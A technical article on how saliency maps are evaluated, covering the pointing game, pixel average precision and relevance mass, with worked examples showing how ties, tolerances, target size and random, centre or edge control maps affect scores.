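# The pointing game and pixel average precision for saliency maps, and the random, centre and edge maps that can match attribution methods

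## Saliency maps and how they are tested

A saliency map assigns a number to each pixel or small patch of an image. The number estimates how much that part of the image matters to some output of a model, such as an image classifier's score for the class "dog". Software usually draws the map as a heatmap, often with high values in red. The procedure that computes the map from a trained model and an input is called an attribution method, and many papers call the result an attribution map.

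Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built an early map of this kind from a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. They slid a grey square across it and recorded, at each position, the probability that a classifier assigned to "pomeranian". Plotting the drop in probability at every position gives a saliency map for that photograph and that class. The map peaks on the dog's face, where covering it made the probability drop markedly. When the square hid the face but left the ball in view, the classifier's top label changed to "tennis ball".

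A saliency map is computed for one image and one class, so a different class can produce a quite different map of the same image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give a more useful example, a photograph of several sheep for which a standard classifier also predicted "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which led them to suspect that the training data contained few black sheep, something the label alone would not have suggested.

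A model's output does not determine which saliency map is correct. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define feature attribution as a function that takes a model and an input of *d* values and returns *d* importance scores. They point out that a single prediction leaves infinitely many solutions for the *d* unknown scores. Each attribution method adds its own assumptions to pick one, so two methods can return different maps for the same model, image and class.

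### The main families of method

The plain gradient is the simplest method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of the class score $S_c(I)$ for an image $I$ with respect to every pixel, which needs only one backward pass through the network. Each pixel's value in the map is the largest absolute derivative across its three colour channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

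Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivatives can change sharply between images that no person could tell apart. To smooth out these changes, SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The researchers saw little visible change beyond 50 copies.

Integrated gradients deals with a different fault, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so the plain gradient assigns $x$ no importance, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 caused the whole rise. Their method starts from a baseline input $x'$, usually a black image, and accumulates gradients along the straight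 line to the real input:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ full credit for the rise of 1. In general, the values add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

With a black baseline, the factor in front of the integral multiplies it by the image itself. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black-to-white edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even when the gradients contain no edge.

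Class activation mapping, or CAM, uses the last convolutional layer of a network, which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used networks that average each feature map $f_k$ to one number and then add those numbers using a weight $w_k^c$ for each class. Applying the same weights to the feature maps before averaging gives the CAM map, $M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$. Only networks with that averaging step have such weights, so in Grad-CAM Selvaraju and colleagues replaced them with averaged gradients, which are available in any convolutional network, and kept only the positive part of the sum. Both kinds of map are coarse. On the widely used VGG-16 network, a Grad-CAM map is a 14 by 14 grid stretched to the size of the photograph.

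Another family of methods sends a signal backwards through the network under rules that differ from the ordinary gradient. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, starts with an activation and runs the layers in reverse, discarding negative values on the way down to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a basic rule in which each neuron's share is proportional to what it fed forward. The total stays the same from layer to layer, and a pixel can end with a positive value, as evidence for the class, or a negative one, as evidence against it. Excitation backprop, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), divides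 the signal similarly but ignores negative weights, so the shares behave as probabilities. Its contrastive version subtracts a map for "not elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes the places the two have in common.

Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the model's output changes. Occlusion does this by covering parts of the image with a grey square. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, runs the model on each masked image, and gives every pixel the average score over the masks that left it visible. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

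Attention maps come from transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and pass information between the patches according to attention weights. The weights of a single layer form a map usually called raw attention. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout for text models. Rollout combines the weights of all the layers and accounts for residual connections, the direct links that carry each patch's own values forward from layer to layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a version for images that averages the weights within each layer, mixes the average half and half with an identity matrix to represent the residual connections, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that rollout assumes patches combine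 linearly in proportion to the attention weights.

Rollout takes no class as input, so it returns the same map for an image whichever class is being explained. Deconvolution takes a class, but Selvaraju and colleagues report that its maps for different classes look nearly identical. Such maps can still highlight the object in a photograph with a single prominent object.

### Localisation and faithfulness

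Researchers test saliency maps for two different properties, localisation and faithfulness. Localisation is how well a map matches a target mask, the set of pixels that the tester counts as correct. The mask may come from a box drawn around an object, a traced outline, or a record of which part of the image an editing tool changed. Faithfulness is how well a map matches the parts of the image that change the model's output when someone alters them.

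Petsiuk and colleagues measure faithfulness by deletion. They remove pixels from the highest ranked to the lowest on the map and track the model's probability for the class. If the map is right, the probability should fall sharply early on. Their insertion test restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image in the same order, and the probability should rise early.

A map can do well on one test and badly on the other. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. A map that marks the road correctly shows what the model used, but it scores lower against a box drawn around the car. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar case, in which integrated gradients for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted pixels on the leaf. They could not rule out that the leaf contributed to the prediction. A low localisation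 score may therefore reflect either a bad map or a good map of a model that relies on the background.

Selvaraju and colleagues ran the two tests separately. To test faithfulness, they measured the rank correlation between each method's maps and occlusion maps on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps order the pixels identically. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and CAM 0.208. Grad-CAM's score shows weak agreement, even though the method was among the best of its time at locating objects.

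Localisation became an early test of saliency maps because finding objects was already a research goal. Weakly supervised localisation means finding objects with a model trained only on image labels, without boxes or masks, and saliency maps suited the task well. Simonyan and colleagues entered gradient maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and got 46.4% error with five guesses per image, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used location labels in training. Zhou and colleagues later reduced the weakly supervised error to 37.1% with CAM. Boxes are the right standard when the aim is to find the object, but a more doubtful one when the aim is to explain the classifier. They were already available, though, and researchers kept using them.

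The pointing game and pixel average precision also needed little computation and no new labelling. Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the target, and ran it on 4,952 PASCAL images with existing boxes and 40,137 COCO images with existing outlines. Once the map exists, scoring it takes one lookup and no further run of the model. The same annotations can be used for pixel average precision, which rewards a map for ranking target pixels above the rest. Neither score requires choosing what to put in place of a deleted pixel.

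Faithfulness tests have to replace the pixels they hide with something. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch of image on a plain canvas might lead a classifier to answer "balloon", and they chose blur for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. Sundararajan and colleagues object more broadly that a model's score may fall simply because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. These problems make it easy to see the appeal of comparing a map with a bounding box, as the pointing game does. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) calls the pointing game one of the predominant evaluations of saliency methods.

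### The trouble with a raw score

A high localisation score can also result from how photographs are composed. People tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, and objects tend to have clear outlines and more fine detail than the sky or wall behind them. In datasets with these tendencies, a smooth blob at the centre of every image will often cover the target, and so will the output of a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, although neither uses the model. A control map is a map made without the model and scored in exactly the same way as the attribution methods.

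In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran such controls on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region. The model was a detector of AI-made images, and the target was the altered region. In the pointing game, the edge filter scored 0.650, and occlusion, the best attribution method they could score on all 200 images, scored 0.605.

Occlusion's score of 0.605 means that the peak of its map lies inside the edit in about three photographs out of five. The edge filter scores slightly higher without using the detector, so the hits alone cannot show that occlusion found what the detector responds to. They might come from the detector's sensitivity to the edits, or from edited objects that happen to be large, central or sharply outlined.

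## How the pointing game scores a map

The pointing game scores a saliency map using only its highest point. Later versions make small changes to Zhang and colleagues' procedure, some of which can change a method's score by ten points or more.

### The protocol

The tester starts with a trained classifier and a photograph in which people have marked the objects, say two dogs and a bicycle. The tester picks one of these classes, such as "dog", and uses the attribution method to compute a map for the classifier's "dog" output. The map scores a hit if its highest point lies on either dog, and a miss otherwise. The tester then computes and scores a new map for "bicycle" in the same way. On COCO, this came to about 116,000 maps per method, almost three per image.

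The accuracy for a class $c$ is the share of its maps that hit:

$$\text{Acc}_c=\frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c+\text{misses}_c}$$

The final score is the mean of the per-class accuracies, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A method that hits 900 of 1,000 people and 50 of 100 bicycles hits 86% of all targets but scores 70%, the mean of 90% and 50%.

Averaging by class can lower scores on small samples. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduced TorchRay, a software library with a new implementation of the pointing game. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, ran this implementation on the first 100 COCO images and noticed that it scored every class absent from those images as 0%. Grad-CAM scored 48.9% on those 100 images and 57.1% on the first 1,000. They attributed the gap mainly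 to the missing classes, since they had no reason to think the first 100 images were harder.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure how well a map singles out one kind of object in a crowded scene, which does not require the map to cover the whole object. Coverage mattered more in another of their experiments, on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, where they kept the part of each map above a threshold, drew the tightest box around it, and compared that box with the true one. Contrastive excitation backprop, their best method in the pointing game, got 57.0% of the boxes wrong, while the plain version got 38.7% wrong. The contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to point at the object but gives a poor box.

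The box experiment also needed a threshold, which they tuned separately for each method on held-out images. The pointing game uses only the map's highest point and needs no threshold, so they considered it a fairer comparison between different types of map.

The pointing game is also meant to keep the classifier's own mistakes out of the score. The tester supplies the correct class, so a map can score a hit even when the classifier's top label for the photograph is wrong. The classifier still affects the result. On PASCAL, contrastive excitation backprop scored 78.7% with CNN-S, an improved version of the early network AlexNet, and 85.1% with the deeper GoogleNet. Sagemüller and Verdier object that a saliency method can only do as well at the pointing game as its underlying classifier allows.

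### Chance and the 15-pixel tolerance

A map of uniform noise gives the chance rate. Every one of the image's $N$ pixels is equally likely to hold the highest value, so if the target $T$ contains $|T|$ pixels, the probability of a hit is

$$P(\text{hit})=\frac{|T|}{N}$$

A random map's chance of a hit is the share of the image area that the target $T$ covers. When the class has several instances, $T$ includes all of them, so if a flock of sheep fills 40% of a photograph, the chance is 40%. The chance rate for a whole dataset is calculated like the score, by averaging the area shares within each class and then averaging over classes.

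A score of 60% is impressive if the targets cover 5% of the image but rather weak if they cover half of it, because a random point hits larger targets more often. Uniform noise is also an easy baseline to beat, since a fixed point at the centre of every image scored 69.5% on PASCAL.

Zhang and colleagues raised the chance rate further by extending every target by 15 pixels. They did this to accommodate CAM, whose maps had only 7 cells along the image's shorter side. That side was 224 pixels long, so each cell was 32 pixels wide. A map could therefore mark the correct cell and still have its peak up to 16 pixels from the spot that mattered. The 15-pixel tolerance covers nearly all of that error.

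The tolerance helps most with small targets. A box of 30 by 30 pixels in a 224 by 224 image covers 900 of 50,176 pixels, or 1.8%. With a square margin of 15 pixels on each side it becomes 60 by 60 and covers 7.2%, so the chance rate is four times as high. A box of 150 by 150 pixels grows from 44.8% to 64.6% of the image, an increase of less than half. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$ with margin $t$, away from the image border, the chance rate is

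$$\frac{(w+2t)(h+2t)}{N}$$

Facebook Research's TorchRay measures the margin slightly differently. Its documentation defines a hit as a point whose straight-line distance to the target is at most 15 pixels. This rounds off the corners of the margin, so the small box and its margin cover 6.8% of the image instead of 7.2%.

Researchers still use the tolerance where the original reason for it no longer applies. Facebook Research's code for the *pointing game* sets it to 15 pixels by default for every method, including those that give a separate value to each pixel. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) used the same 15 pixels to compare maps from many layers of a network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead reports scores from another toolkit, Quantus, under a definition with no tolerance. The same maps could get noticeably different scores under the two definitions,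 especially where the objects are small.

### Boxes, outlines and the difficult subset

The boxes that Zhang and colleagues used on PASCAL include some background, which COCO's traced outlines leave out. A round ball fills about 79% of its box, and a thin diagonal pole fills much less. A map that peaks on the grass between a horse's legs scores a hit against the box, but it scores a hit against the outline only if the peak is within 15 pixels of the horse.

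Scores on COCO are much lower. Contrastive excitation backprop with GoogleNet scored 85.1% on PASCAL and 53.8% on COCO. The stricter targets probably explain part of this difference, but COCO also has 80 classes, and many of its photographs show several at once. The two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

Large objects make the game too easy, so Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a "difficult" subset. An image belongs to the subset for a given class if that class's boxes or outlines together cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. The same image can therefore be difficult for "bottle" but not for "person".

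The limit on area keeps the chance rate below 25%, at least before the tolerance enlarges the targets. Requiring another class in the image makes it harder for a method to score well by marking the same prominent object whatever the class. On PASCAL with GoogleNet, deconvolution's score fell from 74.3% on all images to 49.4% on the difficult ones, while contrastive excitation backprop's fell from 85.1% to 72.3%. One would expect deconvolution to fall further, since its maps hardly change from one class to another. But because the subset applies both conditions together, the smaller targets would also lower its score.

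The difficult subset is not defined by where objects appear, so an image with a small object in the middle can still be included if it also contains an object of another class.

### From a map to a single point

The highest point of a map can depend on a single pixel, so processing the map before finding that point can change the score. Zhang and colleagues blurred the plain gradient, deconvolution and LRP maps, which tend to be sparse and noisy. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2% of the image's longer side, or about 4.5 pixels for a 224 by 224 image, and report that it slightly improved the scores.

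Fong and colleagues needed much more blur because their method produces a mask of zeros and ones, which has no single highest point. The method searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred. They added together masks of four sizes and blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side, about 20 pixels. They also chose smaller masks for COCO because its objects are smaller. The point that is scored depends on these choices as well as on the masks.

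Heavy smoothing can also move the peak to the wrong place. Sagemüller and Verdier found that, in one version of their method, stronger smoothing when computing a map tended to push its highest point to the edge of the image. They corrected this with a window that suppresses values near the border, which raised that version's score on 100 PASCAL images from 52.4% to 76.4%. They acknowledge that such a window can be read as prior knowledge about where objects are. Some of the 24-point gain may therefore come from how people compose photographs rather than from the classifier.

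Several less visible choices have effects of similar size:

- A layer of a network has many channels, and a gradient map has to combine them into one value per position. With VGG-16 on PASCAL, Rebuffi and colleagues got 86.6% by taking the largest absolute value and 76.8% by taking the sum, each at its best layer.
- The layer itself matters. Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 did worse at every other layer they tried than at the last convolutional one. Zhang and colleagues chose a layer for each network using held-out images.
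- The Quantus settings in *Playing the Network Backward* replace every value with its absolute value before the search for the maximum. A pixel that counts strongly against the class can then become the highest point.
- Many methods have adjustable parameters. *Playing the Network Backward* selected settings for LRP-ε, a version of LRP with a small constant that stabilises its divisions, in two ways. On ResNet-50 the setting with the best localisation on validation images scored 77.5% in the pointing game, and the setting with the best faithfulness scored 69.9%.

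The game gives repeatable results when these choices stay close to the original. Fong and colleagues reimplemented it and, for VGG-16 on PASCAL, came within 0.3 points of the 2016 scores for the plain gradient and both versions of excitation backprop. But their score for deconvolution was 67.5%, compared with 75.5% in 2016, possibly because Zhang and colleagues had used an improved variant of the method.

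### Ties and blocky maps

The protocol calls for a single highest point, but some methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, can give the same highest value to hundreds of pixels. Both divide the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour, then hide different combinations of patches and fit a simple model to the classifier's responses. Each patch gets one number, so all the pixels in the highest-scoring patch are tied. Attention maps can also have ties when software enlarges each cell of their coarse grid into a block of equal values.

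Quantus resolves a tie in the map's favour. If $M$ is the set of all pixels that share the highest value, the map scores a hit whenever

$$M\cap T\neq\varnothing$$

A patch of pixels tied for the maximum scores a hit if any of them falls on the target object, even if most of the patch lies on the background. In the extreme case, a completely flat map scores 100% without containing any information, because all of its pixels tie and some of them must lie on the target object.

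Even a random map scores higher under this rule if it is blocky. Suppose a map divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and one block chosen at random has the highest value. A target of 30 by 30 pixels touches between 4 and 9 blocks, depending on how it lines up with the grid, so the chance of a hit is between 2.0% and 4.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random map with a single highest pixel.

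MindSpore's toolkit handles ties differently. It uses a standard function that scans the image row by row from the top and returns the first maximum. In a tied patch, this is the leftmost pixel of the top row, so the outcome can depend on which side of the object the patch extends past. Both rules give the same result when the highest value is unique.

*Playing the Network Backward* measured the effect of ties by scoring the same maps in three ways. It used 565 ImageNet photographs with pixel-level object masks and three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16). The first score follows the Quantus rule. The second is the expected score from picking one of the tied pixels at random, which equals $|M\cap T|/|M|$. For the third, every map is averaged over the same grid of 16 by 16 pixel blocks before scoring, so that all methods are compared at the same resolution.

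The table gives the results for LIME, KernelSHAP and some of the leading methods. LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers, and TIBAV is an attention-based method for transformers. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM.

| Network | Method | Median number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel (%) | One tied pixel at random (%) | After averaging over blocks (%) |
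|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 96.1 | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 1,104 | 89.7 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | TIBAV | 256 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 87.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP-γ | 1 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 96.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 1 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 92.6 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 1,103 | 97.2 | 82.6 | 89.9 |
| VGG-16 | KernelSHAP | 1,011 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-ε | 1 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 90.6 |
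| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 1 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP | 1,014 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 1,058 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 1 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-50 | LayerCAM | 1 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 95.8 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-γ | 1 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 95.8 |

Under the Quantus rule, KernelSHAP or LIME comes first on all three networks. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removes most of their lead. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP drops by almost 13 points and falls below LRP-γ. On VGG-16, LIME goes from 14 points ahead of LRP-ε to slightly behind it. LIME loses about 20 points on each of the other two networks, so its top patch must often extend well beyond the object.

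Averaging over blocks raises the scores of the fine-grained methods because it smooths out isolated noisy pixels, much as blurring does, and gives every map a winning block of 256 pixels, any one of which can count as a hit. TIBAV's score stays at 87.8% because its maps already use this grid.

Averaging maps to a coarser resolution can even reverse the order of two methods that have no ties. On VGG-16, LRP-γ scored 69.2% at full resolution, below the plain gradient at 73.8%, but after averaging it scored 90.8% and the gradient 81.2%. At full resolution, noise can determine where a map's peak falls, while the coarser test mostly measures whether the map has the right general area.

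Small gaps in such a table are also subject to sampling error, since each map counts only as a hit or a miss. For LRP-γ on ViT-B/16, the full-resolution score of 87.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 84.4% to 89.9%, even with 565 photographs.

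## How pixel average precision scores a map

Pixel average precision (pixel AP) measures how well a saliency map ranks pixels inside the target mask above all the other pixels in the image. A map scores a hit in the pointing game if its highest value falls inside the target, but a high pixel AP requires most of the target's pixels to rank near the top.

### Precision and recall at a threshold

The calculation starts with a threshold $\tau$. The tester selects every pixel whose value is at least $\tau$. Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie on the target, and recall is the share of the target's pixels that the selection includes. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, write $s_{ij}$ for the map's value at a pixel and $T_{ij}=1$ for a pixel on the target:

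$$\text{PxPrec}(\tau)=\frac{|\{s_{ij}\ge\tau\}\cap\{T_{ij}=1\}|}{|\{s_{ij}\ge\tau\}|}$$

$$\text{PxRec}(\tau)=\frac{|\{s_{ij}\ge\tau\}\cap\{T_{ij}=1\}|}{|\{T_{ij}=1\}|}$$

Lowering the threshold adds pixels to the selection, so recall can only rise or stay the same, while precision can move either way. Their score, PxAP, goes through the thresholds from the highest to the lowest and adds up

$$\text{PxAP}=\sum_l \text{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\bigl(\text{PxRec}(\tau_l)-\text{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\bigr)$$

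with recall starting at zero. Each term is the precision at one threshold multiplied by the recall gained there, and the sum is the area under the precision-recall curve. A step that selects only background adds nothing to the sum, but it lowers the precision of the steps after it. If no two pixels have the same value, PxAP is simply the average of the precisions at the ranks where target pixels appear. A map that ranks every target pixel above every background pixel scores 1.

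Choe and colleagues pool the pixels from all images in a class before computing PxAP, then average over classes to get the mean pixel average precision (mPxAP), so that every class counts equally. Other researchers compute pixel AP for each image and average the results, which can give a different number for the same maps.

### Why the score has no fixed threshold

Researchers in weakly supervised localisation used to score maps by drawing boxes around their highest values, as Zhang and colleagues did on ImageNet. They scaled each map so that its highest value was 1 and used a fixed threshold, often 0.2. The result depends on how a map's values are spread as well as on how it ranks pixels. If a map's values run from 0 to 1, squaring them lowers a pixel at 0.4 to 0.16, which is below the 0.2 threshold, so the box may shrink. Taking square roots raises the values, so the box may grow. Neither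 change affects the map's pixel AP, because the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

Choe and colleagues found this problem in published comparisons. On a photograph of a duck, the CAM map peaks sharply on the face. Hide-and-seek, a later method that hides random patches of the training images, spreads its map over more of the body. The wider map gives a better box at some fixed thresholds, but the difference shrinks when each map uses its own best threshold. The best threshold also varied greatly between datasets and networks, and researchers had chosen theirs in different ways. The hide-and-seek paper describes picking a threshold by looking at a few examples.

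The published scores had meanwhile risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on a standard set of bird photographs. When Choe and colleagues removed the dependence on a fixed threshold and gave every method the same amount of labelled data for tuning, none of the five most recent methods made a major improvement over CAM. Thresholds only partly explained the rise. The older scores also required the classifier to name the object correctly, so a better classifier could raise them without a better map.

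PxAP needs masks because boxes include background, which makes the count of target pixels inexact. For datasets that have only boxes, Choe and colleagues proposed MaxBoxAccV2. At each threshold, it draws a box around every connected region of selected pixels and compares the best of these boxes with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For each required IoU of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it computes the share of images that reach that IoU at the threshold that works best for the whole dataset. The score is the average of the three shares.

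### An example with ten pixels

In this example, an image has ten pixels, three of them on the target, and two maps each assign a different value to every pixel. Map A ranks the target pixels 2nd, 3rd and 5th, and Map B ranks them 1st, 9th and 10th. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls, leaving out the steps that add only background to both selections.

| Pixels selected | Precision, map A | Recall, map A | Precision, map B | Recall, map B |
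|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 3/10 | 1 | 3/10 | 1 |

Averaging the precisions at the three steps where recall rises gives

$$\text{AP}_A=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac23+\tfrac35\right)=0.589$$

$$\text{AP}_B=\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac29+\tfrac3{10}\right)=0.507$$

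Pixel AP scores map A higher than map B, but the pointing game favours map B. Map A highlights the right general area but misses in the pointing game because its highest pixel is background. Map B hits because its highest pixel is on the target, although it ranks the other two target pixels below all the background pixels.

### Relevance mass and related scores

Neither score depends on how much larger one value is than another. Relevance mass does. It is the share of a map's positive values that lies inside the target mask:

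$$\text{mass}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_{i,j}\max(s_{ij},0)}$$

The next table assigns values to maps A and B and adds a map C, which ranks the three target pixels first.

| Map | Target ranks | Values from highest to lowest | Pointing game | Pixel AP | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 5 | 10, 9, 8, … 1 | miss | 0.589 | 23/55 = 41.8% |
| B | 1, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8, … 1 | hit | 0.507 | 13/55 = 23.6% |
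| B with a taller peak | 1, 9, 10 | 50, 9, 8, … 1 | hit | 0.507 | 53/95 = 55.8% |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 19, 18, 17, … 10 | hit | 1.000 | 54/145 = 37.2% |

With evenly spaced values, map A has a higher relevance mass than map B, as well as a higher pixel AP. Raising map B's peak from 10 to 50 gives it the higher relevance mass without changing its pointing game result or pixel AP. Map C beats map A in the pointing game and has a perfect pixel AP, but its relevance mass is lower than map A's because its seven background pixels all have fairly high values. Subtracting 9 from every value in map C would raise its relevance mass to 49.1% without changing the ranking of its pixels.

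Several papers use nearly the same formula under different names. *Score-CAM* (2019) called it the energy-based pointing game and measured the share of saliency inside a bounding box, but noted that object outlines would be more accurate. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, reports that recent studies use it frequently. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek proposed relevance mass accuracy, which uses pixel-level masks. They tested it on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where a model answers questions about particular objects and the plain grey background doesn't help it answer.

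Arras and colleagues wanted a score that did not require a map to cover the whole object, since a classifier may rely on only part of it. Pixel AP does depend on coverage. Suppose a dog fills 30% of a photograph and a classifier recognises it by the face, which is a fifth of the dog. A map that is positive on the face and zero everywhere else gets a relevance mass of 100% and a hit in the pointing game. For pixel AP, the face contributes a recall of 0.2 at a precision of 1. All the other pixels are tied at zero, so they enter together and contribute a recall of 0.8 at a precision of 0.3:

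$$0.2\times1+0.8\times0.3=0.44$$

Relevance mass also has a weakness, because many small background values can add up to a large total. *G-CAME* (2023) tested D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors. The highest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the correct box in 86% of cases, but only 18.4% of the map's total value did. RISE's average scores stay above zero even on the background, which is probably why D-RISE puts so much of its total outside the box.

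Removing a map's low values can raise its relevance mass without moving its peak. Kuturin and colleagues prepared a map for display by cutting off everything below its 80th percentile, which raised its relevance mass from 0.278 to 0.476 and lowered its pixel AP from 0.486 to 0.434. The cut removes background values from the total, but it also gives most pixels the same value, which discards their order.

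A less drastic change is min-max normalisation, which subtracts a map's lowest value and then divides by the range. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) applied it before computing the energy-based score, but the formula in *Score-CAM* has no such step. The 2021 paper reports a score of 51.1% for Score-CAM's maps on 1,000 ImageNet images, while *Score-CAM* reports over 60%. Using different images could also produce a gap that large, so we can't tell from these two figures how much the normalisation matters.

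*The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) measured the mass inside an object's outline after enlarging the outline by about four pixels with a 9 by 9 pixel kernel. It included examples where the pointing game was too generous or too strict. Maps for "zebra" and "person" both scored hits, although the first had 61.6% of its mass on the target and the second only 14.7%. A map for "horse" narrowly missed its target even though 64.6% of its mass was inside.

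The two scores also ranked methods differently in the tests on COCO. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. On ResNet-50 it came last of the six methods in the pointing game, with 25.9%, but third in the Weighting Game, with 24.5%. LayerCAM scored higher in the pointing game, at 28.8%, but lower in the Weighting Game, at 20.3%.

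Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, uses only the ranking of the pixels. If the target has $K$ pixels, it is the share of the map's $K$ highest-valued pixels that lie on the target. Map A scores 2/3 and map B scores 1/3. Unlike pixel AP, it measures precision at a single cut-off, so it ignores where the remaining target pixels rank.

### What a random map scores

In a map of uniform noise, the pixels selected at any threshold are a random sample of the image. Precision therefore stays near $|T|/N$, the fraction of the image's pixels that lie on the target, as recall goes from 0 to 1. The area under this flat curve is also about $|T|/N$, which is the pointing game's chance rate without the 15-pixel tolerance.

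The approximation is poor for very small images. If $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, the exact average over all random rankings is

$$E[\text{AP}]=\frac{1}{N}\left[H_N+\frac{|T|-1}{N-1}\,(N-H_N)\right]$$

For ten pixels with three targets, the formula gives 0.450. This is well above the area share of 0.3 because a target pixel ranked first by chance contributes a precision of 1. Map B's 0.507 is therefore only slightly better than chance. In a 224 by 224 image with the same share of target pixels, the formula gives 0.300, and the difference from the area share is negligible.

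Kuturin and colleagues scored random maps on their edited photographs and found an average pixel AP of 0.170 and an average relevance mass of 0.168. The expected relevance mass of a uniform random map is also the target's share of the image area, so the two figures should nearly agree.

As in the pointing game, the chance level rises with target size, so scores from datasets with different target sizes are not comparable, even for the same method and model. Scores for large and small objects within a dataset are not comparable either. Raatikainen and Rahtu report that Grad-CAM's Weighting Game score on ResNet-50 fell from 30.5% on all objects to 11.9% on objects covering less than a tenth of the image. Some of that fall would occur with random maps too.

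A completely flat map always scores a hit in the Quantus version of the pointing game. Its pixel AP is only the object's share of the image area, because all the map's pixels enter the selection at once.

### Pooling pixels or averaging images

InterpretDL, a software library for explaining models, computes average precision from one map and one mask at a time. Kuturin and colleagues also score each image separately. PxAP instead compares pixels from different photographs, which can lower the score even when each map is perfect on its own.

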